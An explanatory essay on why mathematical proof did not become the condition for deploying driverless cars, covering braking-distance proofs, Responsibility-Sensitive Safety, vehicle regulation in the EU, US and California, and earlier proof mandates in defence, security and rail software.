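# Why formal verification did not become the gate for deploying autonomous vehicles

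## Deployment gates and the kinds of evidence they can use

A driverless car is a road vehicle whose hardware and software do all of the driving, with no human ready to take over. It must pass a deployment gate before it can carry the public. A deployment gate is a condition that a system must meet before it operates in public, together with whoever decides whether the system meets it. Some researchers and companies expected the condition for driverless cars to be a mathematical proof of safety. Instead, it became a mixture of tests on catalogues of traffic situations, written arguments for safety, limits on where and when the cars may drive, and permits that an authority can restrict or withdraw. This history now interests people outside the car industry because some researchers have proposed proof as a condition for releasing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the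 day.

### What an automated driving system does

Regulators call the technology an automated driving system (ADS). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's rulebook for approving such systems, defines an ADS as hardware and software that can together perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis under stated conditions. The task includes steering, braking, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. Some parts of the task happen within milliseconds, such as braking for a sudden hazard, and others over seconds, such as deciding whether to overtake.

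Engineers usually divide automated driving into perception, prediction, planning and control. Boss, a converted Chevrolet Tahoe, is an early example. It won the 2007 Urban Challenge, a race through staged city traffic organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) describes its software. Perception combined readings from 17 sensors, including laser rangefinders, radars and GPS, into one model of the road, the fixed obstacles and the other vehicles. Prediction estimated where each moving vehicle would be over the next few seconds. It extended the vehicle's track for short intervals and used the road layout for longer ones. Planning had three layers. The first found the fastest route, the second applied the traffic rules and decided when to break them, and the third generated a set of possible paths and picked the best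 one that hit nothing. Control turned that path into movements of the steering column and the brake pedal.

Everything after perception in Boss worked from estimates. Its sensor software used probabilistic methods and rules of thumb for each type of sensor, for instance to filter out false radar echoes. Later systems use components that learn from data for more of this work. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) point out in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* that such software keeps changing as the data accumulate. Whoever judges its safety has to decide whether to repeat the checks after each update.

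### A proof about a car and a wall

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property in every case the model allows. A small example has all the parts. A car drives towards a wall at speed v. Its software needs a reaction time τ before the brakes act, and the brakes then slow the car at a constant rate b. During the reaction time the car covers a distance of vτ. It then takes v/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, and so covers another v²/(2b). If d is the distance to the wall when the software first has reason to brake, the car stops in time whenever

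d ≥ vτ + v²/(2b).

The model describes the car's motion as constant speed for τ seconds, then constant braking. The specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do, is that the front of the car never passes the line where the wall stands. The assumptions are that the sensors report d and v correctly, that the reaction never takes longer than τ, that the wall doesn't move, and that the road gives enough grip for braking at rate b. Such assumptions about the road, the weather, the sensors and other road users make up the environment model. Under these assumptions, the result holds for every speed and distance, an infinite number of cases that no amount of test driving could cover.

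A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second and brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 35 metres to stop: 10 to react and 25 to brake. On ice, where the same brakes slow it by only 2 metres per second every second, it needs 110 metres. If it starts to react 35 metres from the wall, as the theorem permits, it hits the wall at about 62 km/h. The proof is still correct, but it covers only cars that can brake at 8 metres per second every second, so it gives no information about this car on ice. An engineer could assume ice from the start, but then the car would have to keep 110 metres clear ahead of it on dry summer roads too.

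Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a fuller version that a computer can check. Their car, at position x, approaches a stop sign at position m. At intervals of at most ε seconds it chooses either to brake at rate b or to accelerate at rate A, and it may accelerate only when

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

This condition means that the car would still have room to stop after one more interval of full acceleration. If A is zero, so that the car merely holds its speed for the interval, the condition becomes the wall formula with ε as the reaction time. The proof shows that v² ≤ 2b(m − x) holds at the start and that neither choice can make it false. Since v² cannot be negative, x can never exceed m. The acceleration condition can also serve as a runtime monitor, a simple, separately checked component that overrides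 a complex controller when a safety rule is about to fail. A controller that has learned to drive by trial and error may then do anything except accelerate when the condition is false.

Fulton and colleagues name three assumptions behind proofs of this kind, which correspond closely to perception, prediction and control in an ADS. The first is that the positions of relevant objects are known, at least within some margin, whereas a real car's perception system has to find the stop sign in a camera image. The second, which concerns prediction, is that the proof includes a complete list of what every other road user might do in each situation. The third, which concerns control, is that the equations accurately describe how the car responds to its own brakes and steering. Fulton and colleagues write that if these equations are wrong, the safety condition is wrong too. Planning is the easiest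 part to handle with proof, but it depends on what the other parts supply.

### Tests, arguments and monitoring

A scenario test puts the ADS through a defined traffic situation, in simulation, on a track or on a road. The European Commission sorts scenarios into nominal (ordinary traffic), critical (rare or extreme conditions, such as heavy rain or low sun in the cameras) and failure (a component breaks).

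An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of places, roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the makers designed the ADS. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows the geographical part of its Northern California ODD as a shaded map, and the state approved an enlarged version in November 2025. An ODD can also exclude ice. This would keep the car in the wall example on roads where its theorem applies, provided the car detects the ice.

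A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence can include test results, road data, engineering analysis and, if one exists, a proof. In-service monitoring means collecting and reporting data on how the ADS performs after deployment, so that an authority can change or withdraw its permission.

Zhao and colleagues, four engineers at Ohio State University, rated formal methods, simulated scenario samples and road tests on a scale of 0 to 10. They put formal methods first on coverage, because a proof can cover every situation in a suitably abstract model, and on ease of rechecking the system after a software update. Formal methods came last on realism, and the engineers noted that industry used them less than simulation. Road tests match reality best but rarely run into the unusual situations that matter most. Simulation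 falls in between and needs very large numbers of samples. These ratings are the judgement of specialists who favour formal methods, not measurements, but they describe the same trade-off as the wall example, in which a proof covers everything in the model but the model may omit situations that occur on the road.

The European Commission defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Evidence that a vehicle's risk is not unreasonable therefore has to compare it with the risk of manual driving. A proof that a car never passes a wall does not provide that comparison, though it might support an argument that does.

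### Who decides

Countries differ in who decides whether a vehicle can be deployed. Europe and much of the world use type approval, which requires an authority to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer sells it. For an automated driving system in the EU, the approval authority or a technical service working for it assesses the system against the European Commission's specifications, and the authority then issues a certificate. The manufacturer must also define an identification number for the software relevant to the approval.

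The United States relies on self-certification, in which manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards and no government body approves them before sale. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2020), explained in a notice on those standards that the law requires manufacturers to certify compliance, and that the agency uses the test procedures in the standards for its own checks. In a submission to the Australian government, the American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US carmakers, described the American system as "trust-but verify" and type approval as "verify-but-trust".

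American states can add their own gate to the one the manufacturer controls. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the current requirements, which include 50,000 miles of testing at each phase for a light vehicle or 500,000 for a heavy truck, and a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operations. The DMV reviews that case and may consult outside experts, according to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The DMV can later limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions.

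Neither type approval nor self-certification determines what kind of evidence is required. A type-approval authority could require a formal proof, and so could a company that certifies its own cars.

### Chronology

- 3 November 2007: Eleven driverless vehicles start the Urban Challenge final on a former air base in Victorville, California, each with a chase vehicle behind it that can trigger an emergency stop. Six finish, by DARPA's account.
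- June 2011: Sarah Loos, André Platzer and Ligia Nistor present a formal proof for an adaptive cruise control system, which Fulton and colleagues later cite as a typical success of the method.
- 2016: Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation publish *Driving to Safety*, on how many miles of driving it would take to demonstrate reliability. On 20 September the US Department of Transportation floats government approval before deployment, a possible departure from self-certification, as the law firm Dykema's *U.S. DOT/NHTSA Issues Federal Highly Automated Vehicle Policy* (2016) notes.
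- 2017: Waymo begins driverless tests in Phoenix. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, publishes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances and proper responses.
- October 2018: California gives Waymo the state's first permit to test on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat, as reported in Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018).
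- 3 December 2020: The US regulator asks for public comment on possible federal rules, in NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020).
- 2021: Germany passes a law in July for cars that need no human fallback within their ODD. On 30 September the California DMV (2021) issues deployment permits to Waymo and to its rival Cruise, which let them charge for autonomous services. Cruise has since lost its permit, as a California State Assembly paper records.
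- 5 August 2022: The European Commission adopts its type-approval rules for the ADS of fully automated vehicles, covering predefined areas, fixed routes and automated valet parking.
- 21 November 2025: California enlarges Waymo's territory, which in the north had stopped at the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.
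- 28 April 2026: California adopts its new permit rules, with the safety-case requirement.
- June 2026: Waymo recalls more than 3,800 robotaxis after at least 13 entries into freeway construction zones, as reported in ABC7 News' *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). On 24 June a UN forum adopts the first global rules for ADS, a date that comes from The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).
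- 11 November 2026: California bars Waymo from the state's freeways after more cars enter active construction zones. The order stands until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

### Five explanations

People have offered five explanations for why formal proof did not become the gate for deploying autonomous vehicles. Several could be true together, and they also influence one another. A regulator who believes that nobody can prove a car safe will not write proof into law, so the lack of a legal requirement may be a result of technical difficulty rather than a separate cause.

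1. Proof was technically out of reach. Fulton and colleagues concluded that current techniques were "not sufficient for designing safe autonomous cyber-physical systems", although they also called pessimism about formal methods premature. What matters here is how much of a real driving system anyone has managed to verify, and how far the assumptions held on the road.

2. The law never asked for it. The legal texts can settle whether that is true, though not why. When the UN rules were still in draft, their Japanese co-chair told delegates that they rested more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session record at GlobalAutoRegs.

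3. Companies would not wait. On this account the methods might have matured, but firms with cars ready to drive had no reason to hold them back for a theorem. The release criteria that the companies set for themselves are the best evidence.

4. The substitutes were good enough. If tests, safety cases and restricted areas produced cars at least as safe as human drivers, then the lack of a proof cost little. The crash record bears on this directly. So does the freeway order, which can count either way: the evidence before release missed a recurring fault, and monitoring after release caught it.

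5. Few people ever expected proof to be the gate. This answer differs from the others in denying that there is much to explain. A researcher who wrote that driverless cars need strong guarantees may have meant that proof would be useful, or that regulators should require it, or that they would, and only the last of these is a forecast that failed.

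## Who expected proof to be required, and the industries that had required it

Governments required proofs about software long before anyone proposed them for driverless cars. The US Department of Defense required them for its highest grade of computer security, and then, in 1991, the British Ministry of Defence required them for safety-critical software in military equipment. Neither requirement lasted, so these precedents were not encouraging for the researchers who began calling for proofs about cars in about 2011. Their papers, talks and web pages show how many of them wanted proof to be required by law again.

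### Defence Standard 00-55

Defence Standard 00-55 set the UK Ministry of Defence's rules for buying safety-critical software. The ministry started work on it in the early 1980s and released a controversial draft in 1989, according to *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*. The dispute was about formal methods, which are mathematically precise techniques for specifying and analysing software, and include proof. In April 1989 a member of parliament asked whether the standard would make formal methods mandatory. The minister, Tim Sainsbury, replied that consultation would settle how far it would do so, according to Hansard (1989), the parliamentary record. Hansard also records him saying later that month that the ministry was writing a standard because no existing one dealt adequately with safety-related software in defence equipment.

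The interim Defence Standard 00–55 appeared on 5 April 1991. Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, wrote that it "mandates the use of formal methods" in a large and influential part of British industry. According to Chapman's *Industrial Experience with SPARK*, the work suppliers had to deliver included a formal specification of the system's behaviour, formal proofs about both the specification and the code, checks by an independent team, and an analysis of the program's timing, memory use and information flow. Many suppliers were hostile. Amey (2004), in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, remembered a launch event at which industry representatives "queued up to explain that it wouldn't work" and offered no other way to improve software.

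Praxis Critical Systems, the British firm where Chapman and Amey both worked, built the first system intended to meet the whole interim standard. The Ship/Helicopter Operational Limits Instrumentation System (SHOLIS), which dates from 1996 and 1997, advises a ship's crew whether a helicopter manoeuvre is safe in the current wind and sea. The engineers wrote its specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and most of its code in SPARK, a restricted, unambiguous form of the programming language Ada. To show that the code met the specification, they had to prove about 9,000 verification conditions, small logical statements that tools derive from both. About eight engineers did this with one shared server. Chapman reports that proof was more cost-effective than testing at finding faults.

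Amey records no errors from the sea trials and first deployment, but he describes a few problems that surfaced late. One concerned a requirement that the system keep working while someone removed a circuit board and put it back. Z cannot express such an event, so the formal model left it out and the proofs did not cover it. The car on ice in the wall example fails in the same way. Chapman and Amey had reason to present their employer's methods favorably, but SHOLIS shows that a supplier could meet the standard with a small team.

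The second issue of the Ministry of Defence's *Def Stan 00-55* replaced the interim version in August 1997. According to Escher Technologies, which sells tools for formal development, formal specification stayed mandatory at the two highest levels of safety integrity, while at lower levels a supplier could leave out some of the standard's techniques if it justified doing so.

In January 2005 the ministry published a new version of a companion standard, 00-56, which stopped prescribing particular processes and instead required suppliers to justify their systems with safety cases (Hamilton, 2005, *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*). On 29 April the ministry declared 00-55 obsolete (Jolliffe, 2014, *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*). The next version of 00-56, from 2007, required a structured argument with diverse evidence that a system is safe "for a defined purpose within a defined environment"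 (Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, *An Overview of the SoBP for Software in the Context of DS*). A supplier could still offer a proof as part of that evidence, but it no longer had to.

Hamilton says one reason for the change was that the new approach was more flexible, especially for systems with off-the-shelf components. SHOLIS had an advantage because its engineers wrote it with proof in mind. Chapman describes another project, a control system at the highest integrity level, whose developers wrote and tested ordinary code first and planned to convert it to SPARK later. The conversion forced late design changes, progress slowed, and the finished system did not meet its requirements. Off-the-shelf software poses a similar difficulty because its makers usually have not written it for proof either.

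The ministry had therefore moved from proof to safety cases twelve years before Waymo's first driverless tests in Phoenix. But Jolliffe reports that 00-56 never provided the software guidance people had expected, and that the ministry eventually decided to reissue 00-55, which had remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards.

### A security rating and a driverless railway

The American requirement failed for commercial reasons. Kuhn, Chandramouli and Butler (2002), in *Cost Effective Use of Formal Methods in Verification and Validation*, recount the history of the "Orange Book", the Pentagon's criteria for rating secure computer systems. To earn the top rating, A1, a developer had to write formal security requirements and a formal system specification, then prove formally that the specification satisfied the requirements. The rating below it, B3, required the same security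 features but only an informal specification and argument.

Only a handful of A1 systems ever appeared, all for government customers and nearly all under government contract. By 2002, one was on the commercial market. Kuhn and colleagues, who worked at the US standards institute NIST and at NASA, blame evaluations that often took two years or more, and the extra work of the proofs. One developer said the proofs were "not worth the extra effort and cost" because A1 and B3 systems did exactly the same things and most users would accept the added risk of B3. A later federal standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-2, requires only an informal proof at its highest level, detailed enough to convince the tester. By 2002, more than 250 products had been tested under that standard, a figure that covers all four of its levels.

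Proof had more success on the railways. Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since it opened in 1998. Its supplier, Matra Transport, developed the safety-critical train-control software using the B method, a technique for building a program and its proof together. Engineers first write an abstract description of the system and the conditions that must always hold, for example that two trains never occupy the same section of track. They then add detail in steps until a tool can translate the description into code. Each step produces statements that the engineers must prove to show that the more detailed version still meets the conditions.

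A metro line suits this method unusually well. Trains on line 14 run in tunnels, on rails, behind platform doors that keep passengers off the track. One operator runs them all, so no outside train can enter and behave unexpectedly. The proof's environment model describes things engineers built and can inspect, whereas a car's environment model has to describe pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers. The conditions that keep trains apart also stay the same for years.

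Having a single client who can settle what the system should do also helps. Amey describes a smart card project in which Praxis and its customer agreed that a specification in Z would be the final authority on how a new system should behave, and Praxis promised to fix any departure from it at its own expense. He writes that a warranty would have been much harder to agree without such a text. The Paris transport operator, RATP, was in a similar position with line 14, as was the Ministry of Defence with SHOLIS. A single client can also decide to pay for this work. Kuhn and colleagues estimated that formal specification and verification add about 20 per cent to development costs, unless the developer also uses the specification to generate tests, which brings the cost back down.

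### Proof as an option in aviation

Aviation, which regulates software strictly, never made proof compulsory. In May 1993 a computer scientist asked a mailing list whether any standard besides 00-55 required formal methods. Victor Carreno (1993) of NASA replied by email, citing DO-178B, the guidance that aviation authorities used for airborne software. DO-178B treated formal methods as an alternative that might help a manufacturer meet some objectives.

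The successor, DO-178C, gained a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, in 2011. The supplement lets a manufacturer offer proofs as evidence, in some cases instead of tests, and explains what makes a proof acceptable, but it doesn't require proofs. The slides *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* list the reasons for it, among them the money that avionics suppliers and tool vendors were already putting into formal methods, and the methods' success in other industries. The drafting group's two chairs came from an engine-controls company and NASA, and Amey was a member. Some of the pressure for DO-333 thus came from companies that wanted credit for work they had chosen to do.

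Avionics companies had a financial motive for using formal methods. According to Chapman, Lockheed wrote most of the mission computer software for the C130J military transport aircraft in SPARK and reported saving 80 per cent of the budget it had expected to spend on one expensive kind of testing. The saving came from the simplest automated analysis, before anyone attempted proofs. Avionics companies have also proved properties narrower than overall safety. For example, analysts have shown that some Airbus flight-control software never divides by zero or writes beyond the memory set aside for its data.

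### Hoare's question

Tony Hoare of Oxford University, who had devised a logic for proving programs correct in 1969, had concluded by the mid-1990s that most software got by without such proofs. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) recalled that in the 1970s it had seemed reasonable to expect unreliable components to severely limit the size of software, and that people had issued "dire warnings" about computers in hospitals, aircraft, weapons and nuclear power stations.

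Those fears had mostly not come true. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, Hoare estimated that professionally written code contained between one and ten correctable errors per thousand lines, yet software errors explained only about ten of the several thousand deaths that people attributed to dependence on computers. He credited methods that other engineers would recognise. Programmers reviewed designs under strict procedures, ran many targeted tests, built in more safeguards than they needed, and kept removing errors from products already in wide use. Hoare wrote that formal methods and proof played only "a small direct role" in large-scale programming, though they supplied the concepts behind much good practice.

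Removing errors from products already in use is awkward for cars, because some faults will first appear on public roads. Hoare's figures on deaths also come from a time when software rarely had sole control of a machine among the public. Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock (2018), in *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods*, report that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie called software's surprising reliability the "Hoare paradox" and wondered how long it would last as software grew more complex. They think robots and autonomous systems may end it, but they do not ask regulators to demand proof. They call structured safety arguments a successful way to win a regulator's acceptance, and they want formal methods to make those arguments stronger and easier to maintain.

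### The failure of Caltech's car

The programme to apply proof to driverless cars was prompted partly by a failure at DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge race. In the lecture *Emilio Frazzoli, CTO, nuTonomy*, Frazzoli says that Caltech's van, Alice, drove into an intersection and then backed out for no apparent reason. DARPA's director was watching, and Caltech was eliminated. The cause was a bug in the van's decision logic. Frazzoli stressed that a very capable team had worked on the van for months without noticing the bug.

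Emilio Frazzoli had worked on MIT's entry. As with most self-driving cars of the time, its programmers specified what to do in each situation, using a long set of if-then rules or a finite-state machine, a diagram of modes with conditions for switching between them. He spent months on a disused air base, driving a rental car into the robot car's path and adjusting the logic after each mistake. He called such logic "essentially impossible" to debug and verify, and vowed never to do the work again.

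Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, who had been on the Caltech team, later joined Sayan Mitra, Andrew Lamperski and Richard Murray in a formal analysis of part of Alice. They built a mathematical model of the planner, which chose paths, and the controller, which steered along them. They then worked out by hand how the planner must limit the shape of its paths so that the controller can follow them safely. The analysis came too late for the race and did not cover perception, but it established conditions that months of trials had not revealed.

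### What researchers and companies wanted from proof

Three opinions are easy to confuse in this literature. A writer may think that a driverless car needs proof because nothing else would show it is safe, that proof would help alongside other evidence, or that the law should keep a car off the road until someone has proved it safe. Only the third opinion would make proof a gate for deployment.

André Platzer's group at Carnegie Mellon University came close to saying that cars need proof. In *Safe Intersections* (2011), Loos and Platzer called correctness a "crucial prerequisite" for intelligent vehicle control, which might "otherwise do more harm than good". They considered testing invaluable as a sanity check, but argued that even exhaustive testing misses subtle bugs and that formal verification gives the best guarantees. They admitted in the same abstract that formal verification had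 had trouble scaling to systems as complex as cars. Their own proof covered two cars and a traffic light at a crossing, and was a step towards larger proofs.

Symbolaris' *Toward a Driver's License Test for Robotic Cars*, on the group's website, notes that people must pass a test before they may drive and asks what the equivalent gate for a robot would be. The group argued that a test course would not be enough, because any course contains a limited number of situations, and some programs would handle exactly those and fail systematically elsewhere. Human learners can also pass by luck, but they adapt to new situations, which a faulty program does not. The group therefore wanted techniques to prove "whether a robotic car will always do what it should".

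This is a good argument against relying on one fixed test course, but a weaker one against a large and changing collection of tests combined with monitoring on the road. The group adds that telling a safe controller from a lucky one is undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can give the right answer for every possible program. Kuhn and colleagues explain that this limit also applies to automatic proof. Engineers get round it by restricting the kind of system they analyse or by having people guide the proof, so undecidability gives proof no advantage over testing.

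The group also did not say who should set the licence test or whether a law should require it. The US Department of Transportation supported the work through a university research programme, but the website has a disclaimer that the opinions on it are not necessarily the sponsor's. It also has a note that some news reports had exaggerated the results, which may partly explain the later impression that proof was about to become the standard.

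In *Synthesis of Provably Correct Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles in Urban Environments*, Wongpiromsarn, Karaman and Frazzoli wrote that before driverless cars share the road with people, it is "crucial to verify" that the cars operate safely and follow the traffic rules "in any situation". Because there are so many situations, they proposed having software generate the controller from the rules, so that it would be correct by construction. They took the rules from the criteria that DARPA, a government agency, had written in English for judging its Urban Challenge, and translated them into temporal logic, a language for stating what must always or eventually be true.

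The translation showed how loose the English was. One criterion required a car to pass its checkpoints in the correct sequence, which could mean that the car may not touch the second checkpoint until it has passed the first. DARPA allowed a car to drive over the second one early but did not count that crossing. The researchers could find out what DARPA meant because it was a single organiser with a single rulebook, much like the client in the Paris case. Their guarantee was narrower than the claim in their opening sentence, because it held only in road and traffic conditions that met certain assumptions, including that the sensors report the surroundings accurately.

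Frazzoli applied these ideas commercially at nuTonomy, a company that grew out of his work at MIT and tested self-driving taxis in Singapore. Its cars generated a very large number of possible paths and checked each against traffic rules written in a formal language, rather than trying to compute one correct action from the rules. Frazzoli explained that checking takes little computation because the work grows only in proportion to the number of rules, while the rules can combine to produce far too many situations for anyone to program in advance. When no path obeyed every rule, the car used a ranking in which breaking an important rule slightly was worse than breaking a minor one badly. For instance, it could cross the centre line to pass a parked truck, but not if that meant hitting a motorcycle.

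nuTonomy's method uses logic to choose a path, not to prove the car safe. The check shows only that the chosen path breaks the rules least among the candidates, given the sensor data. Regulators had not asked for formal logic, but the company presented it as a practical advantage. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, reported that explicit rules made it easier to explain the car's behaviour to regulators and to show them how the company had corrected a fault. The chief executive, Doug Parker, contrasted this with machine learning, which he called "just like a black box".

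By the time of his MIT lecture, Frazzoli had grown more doubtful. Two years earlier, when he was "young and naive", he had thought that translating the rules of the road into logic would be enough. Then he read them and found them incomplete and inconsistent. He looked for a mathematical definition of right of way, and there wasn't one. Under the basic norm of Swiss traffic law, drivers must not endanger others who follow the rules and should take special care when others appear to be breaking them, but the norm doesn't define special care.

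Even a complete rulebook would leave hard choices. Suppose a pedestrian steps illegally into the road, and the car can avoid them only by a swerve that has some probability p of killing a bystander. If p is zero, the car should swerve, and if p is one, it should not. The answer changes at some value in between, but nobody knows which. The car's vision system adds more uncertainty, since it may give only an 80 per cent probability that the pedestrian exists. Frazzoli said that the community should agree on these thresholds, and did not think an engineer should choose them alone. A proof needs a precise specification of how the car should behave. Frazzoli thought the biggest challenge was that people don't know precisely how they want any vehicle to behave, including one with a human driver.

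Although he was one of the best-known advocates of formal methods for cars, he did not expect the industry to wait until it had settled how to demonstrate safety. He called safety "kind of an open question" and said that Waymo's three million miles had little statistical significance, especially since every software change requires new validation. In the same lecture he predicted that people would be able to summon a driverless car in some cities "within a couple of years", starting with a restricted operational design domain of small areas and good conditions. He thought a car that anyone could buy and use everywhere was at least 20 years off.

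Parasara Sridhar Duggirala of the University of Connecticut connected proof to certification more directly in a 2017 talk, *Role of Formal Verification in Certifying Autonomous Vehicles*. People certify aircraft software by hand, he said, and changing one line can mean certifying the whole system again. He argued that the cost rises exponentially with complexity, so for cars "automating the certification process using Formal Verification is our only hope". In his scheme, a program would take a model of the car and a property such as obedience to traffic laws, and return either a certificate or a counterexample, a specific case in which the car violates the property.

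Duggirala divided the work into traffic rules, manoeuvres such as turning and passing, and the timing of the software. As an example, he took a line from Connecticut's driving manual, on completing a merge within two seconds, and wrote it as a formula. He proposed a "NextGen Traffic Manual" made up entirely of such formulas. None of his three levels covers perception, the part of a car that formal methods handle worst. His success stories included seL4, a small operating-system core that ran on an unmanned helicopter. Its proof took more than 120,000 lines for about 10,000 lines of code, which suggests how much work verification takes. Duggirala clearly thought that certification needed formal verification, but he didn't say which authority should adopt his scheme, and he presented most of it as a list of research directions.

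Four years later, Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia were more cautious. In *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2021), they recalled predictions that fully self-driving cars would be widespread by 2020 and blamed the delay above all on the difficulty of ensuring safety. They believed that formal methods would play "an essential role", and that cars should have guarantees of safety against "reasonably complete scenarios". But they wrote that existing methods do not scale to systems with complex learned perception. They listed safety standards for automated vehicles, including ISO 26262, on the safety of car electronics, and UL 4600, on safety cases. They proposed using formal tools to check compliance with these standards and did not suggest replacing them.

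### Proof as a legal condition

Mobileye came closer than any of these researchers to asking for a formal rule with official force. In the 2017 paper that introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, its engineers called for a common standard that would set minimum requirements for every self-driving car and provide a way to verify that a car meets them. That October its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, urged industry and policymakers to agree on such a standard, so that it would be clear in advance when a driverless car was to blame for a crash. The company had a commercial interest, since it sells driving technology and would have started with its own model. It also did not ask for a proof of the whole car. The formulas govern the car's decisions, and Mobileye proposed to check perception by testing it on data.

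None of the people who argued for proof was a road-vehicle regulator. An official may have raised the idea in a meeting or a little-noticed consultation response, but Duggirala, Frazzoli, and Fremont and colleagues mention no published proposal, though one would have been useful to them. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation floated government approval before deployment, which would have changed who made the decision without requiring a proof.

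The fifth explanation, that few people expected proof to be the gate, therefore fits regulators and companies better than it fits academics. Several researchers wrote that driverless cars could not be trusted without something like proof, and a reader could fairly take that to mean it ought to come before deployment. But they did not predict that any authority would insist on it. The governments that had once required proof were buying the software themselves. The Ministry of Defence could write its demand into a contract, pay for the extra work and say what the helicopter system was for. A road regulator deals with many manufacturers and buys none of their cars, and before requiring proof it would have had to supply the precise traffic rules that Frazzoli could not find.

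## What was proved about driving, and under which assumptions

Researchers have proved that a car can follow another without hitting it, that any number of cars can share a straight motorway without colliding, and that a car can always have an escape manoeuvre available. The proofs assume that sensor readings are correct, or accurate to within a known margin, and they use numbers that a real car has to estimate, such as how hard the car ahead can brake. Most objections to the proofs concern these inputs rather than the mathematics.

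### A motorway full of cruise controls

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car in front. *Adaptive Cruise Control* (Loos, Platzer and Nistor, 2011) begins with two cars on a straight lane. Let x_r and v_r be the position and speed of the rear car, and x_f and v_f those of the front car. Each car can accelerate at up to a, and its hardest possible braking is between b_min and b_max. The rear car's controller receives new information and makes a new decision at least once every ρ seconds.

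The rear car is "safely behind" the front car if

x_r + v_r²/(2·b_min) < x_f + v_f²/(2·b_max).

The left side is the point where the rear car would stop if it braked now at the weakest rate. The right side is the point where the front car would stop if it braked at the hardest rate. As long as the inequality holds, the rear car can stop short of the front car.

The controller may always brake, and it may keep a stationary car where it is. It may hold the car's speed or accelerate only if the gap is wide enough for a worst case, in which the rear car accelerates fully for ρ seconds while the front car brakes as hard as it can. Loos and her colleagues used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion, to prove that a car which starts safely behind and follows this rule always stays safely behind. The stop-sign proof by Fulton and colleagues is the same result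 with a front car that never moves.

In a line of cars, each car may also react to braking later than the one ahead, and in some models these delays add up to a crash. Loos and colleagues ruled this out by proving that each car stays safely behind every car ahead of it, not just the nearest. This part of the proof uses the two-car result without re-proving it, so an engineer who changes the controller has to redo only the two-car proof.

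Lane changes are harder because one car might merge just ahead of you while another merges just behind, and you would have to slow down for the first and speed up for the second. The model avoids this conflict by letting a car enter a lane only where it is already safely behind its new leader and safely ahead of its new follower. During the change, the car counts as present in both lanes. The final theorem covers any number of cars on any number of lanes, with cars joining and leaving throughout.

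In the two-car proof, a human could drive the front car, provided that car never reverses or brakes harder than b_max. The motorway theorem requires every car to obey the rules, so it does not cover a human driver who cuts in too close. It also assumes that acceleration changes instantly and that accurate data reach every car within ρ seconds. Loos and colleagues left sensor error, curved lanes and clock synchronisation to future work. *Efficiency analysis of formally verified adaptive cruise controllers*, a follow-up by Loos, Witmer and colleagues (2013), dealt with wireless messages that may not arrive in time. A controller that allows longer for a message is more likely to receive it, but has to accelerate less in the meantime.

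### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Six years later, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye published a formula for following distance in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The formula was part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which they offered as an alternative to test mileage because they thought mileage could never supply enough evidence. They wanted to turn the legal duty of care, the duty to take reasonable care not to harm others, into mathematics that a car could follow and an outsider could check.

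The formula comes from the same worst case. The front car suddenly brakes at b_max. For ρ seconds the rear car fails to respond and may even be accelerating at a, so it covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + ρ·a. It then brakes at b_min and covers another (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) before it stops. The front car covers only v_f²/(2·b_max). The gap at the start must make up the difference:

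d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Multiplied out, it is the condition that the 2011 cruise control checks before accelerating.

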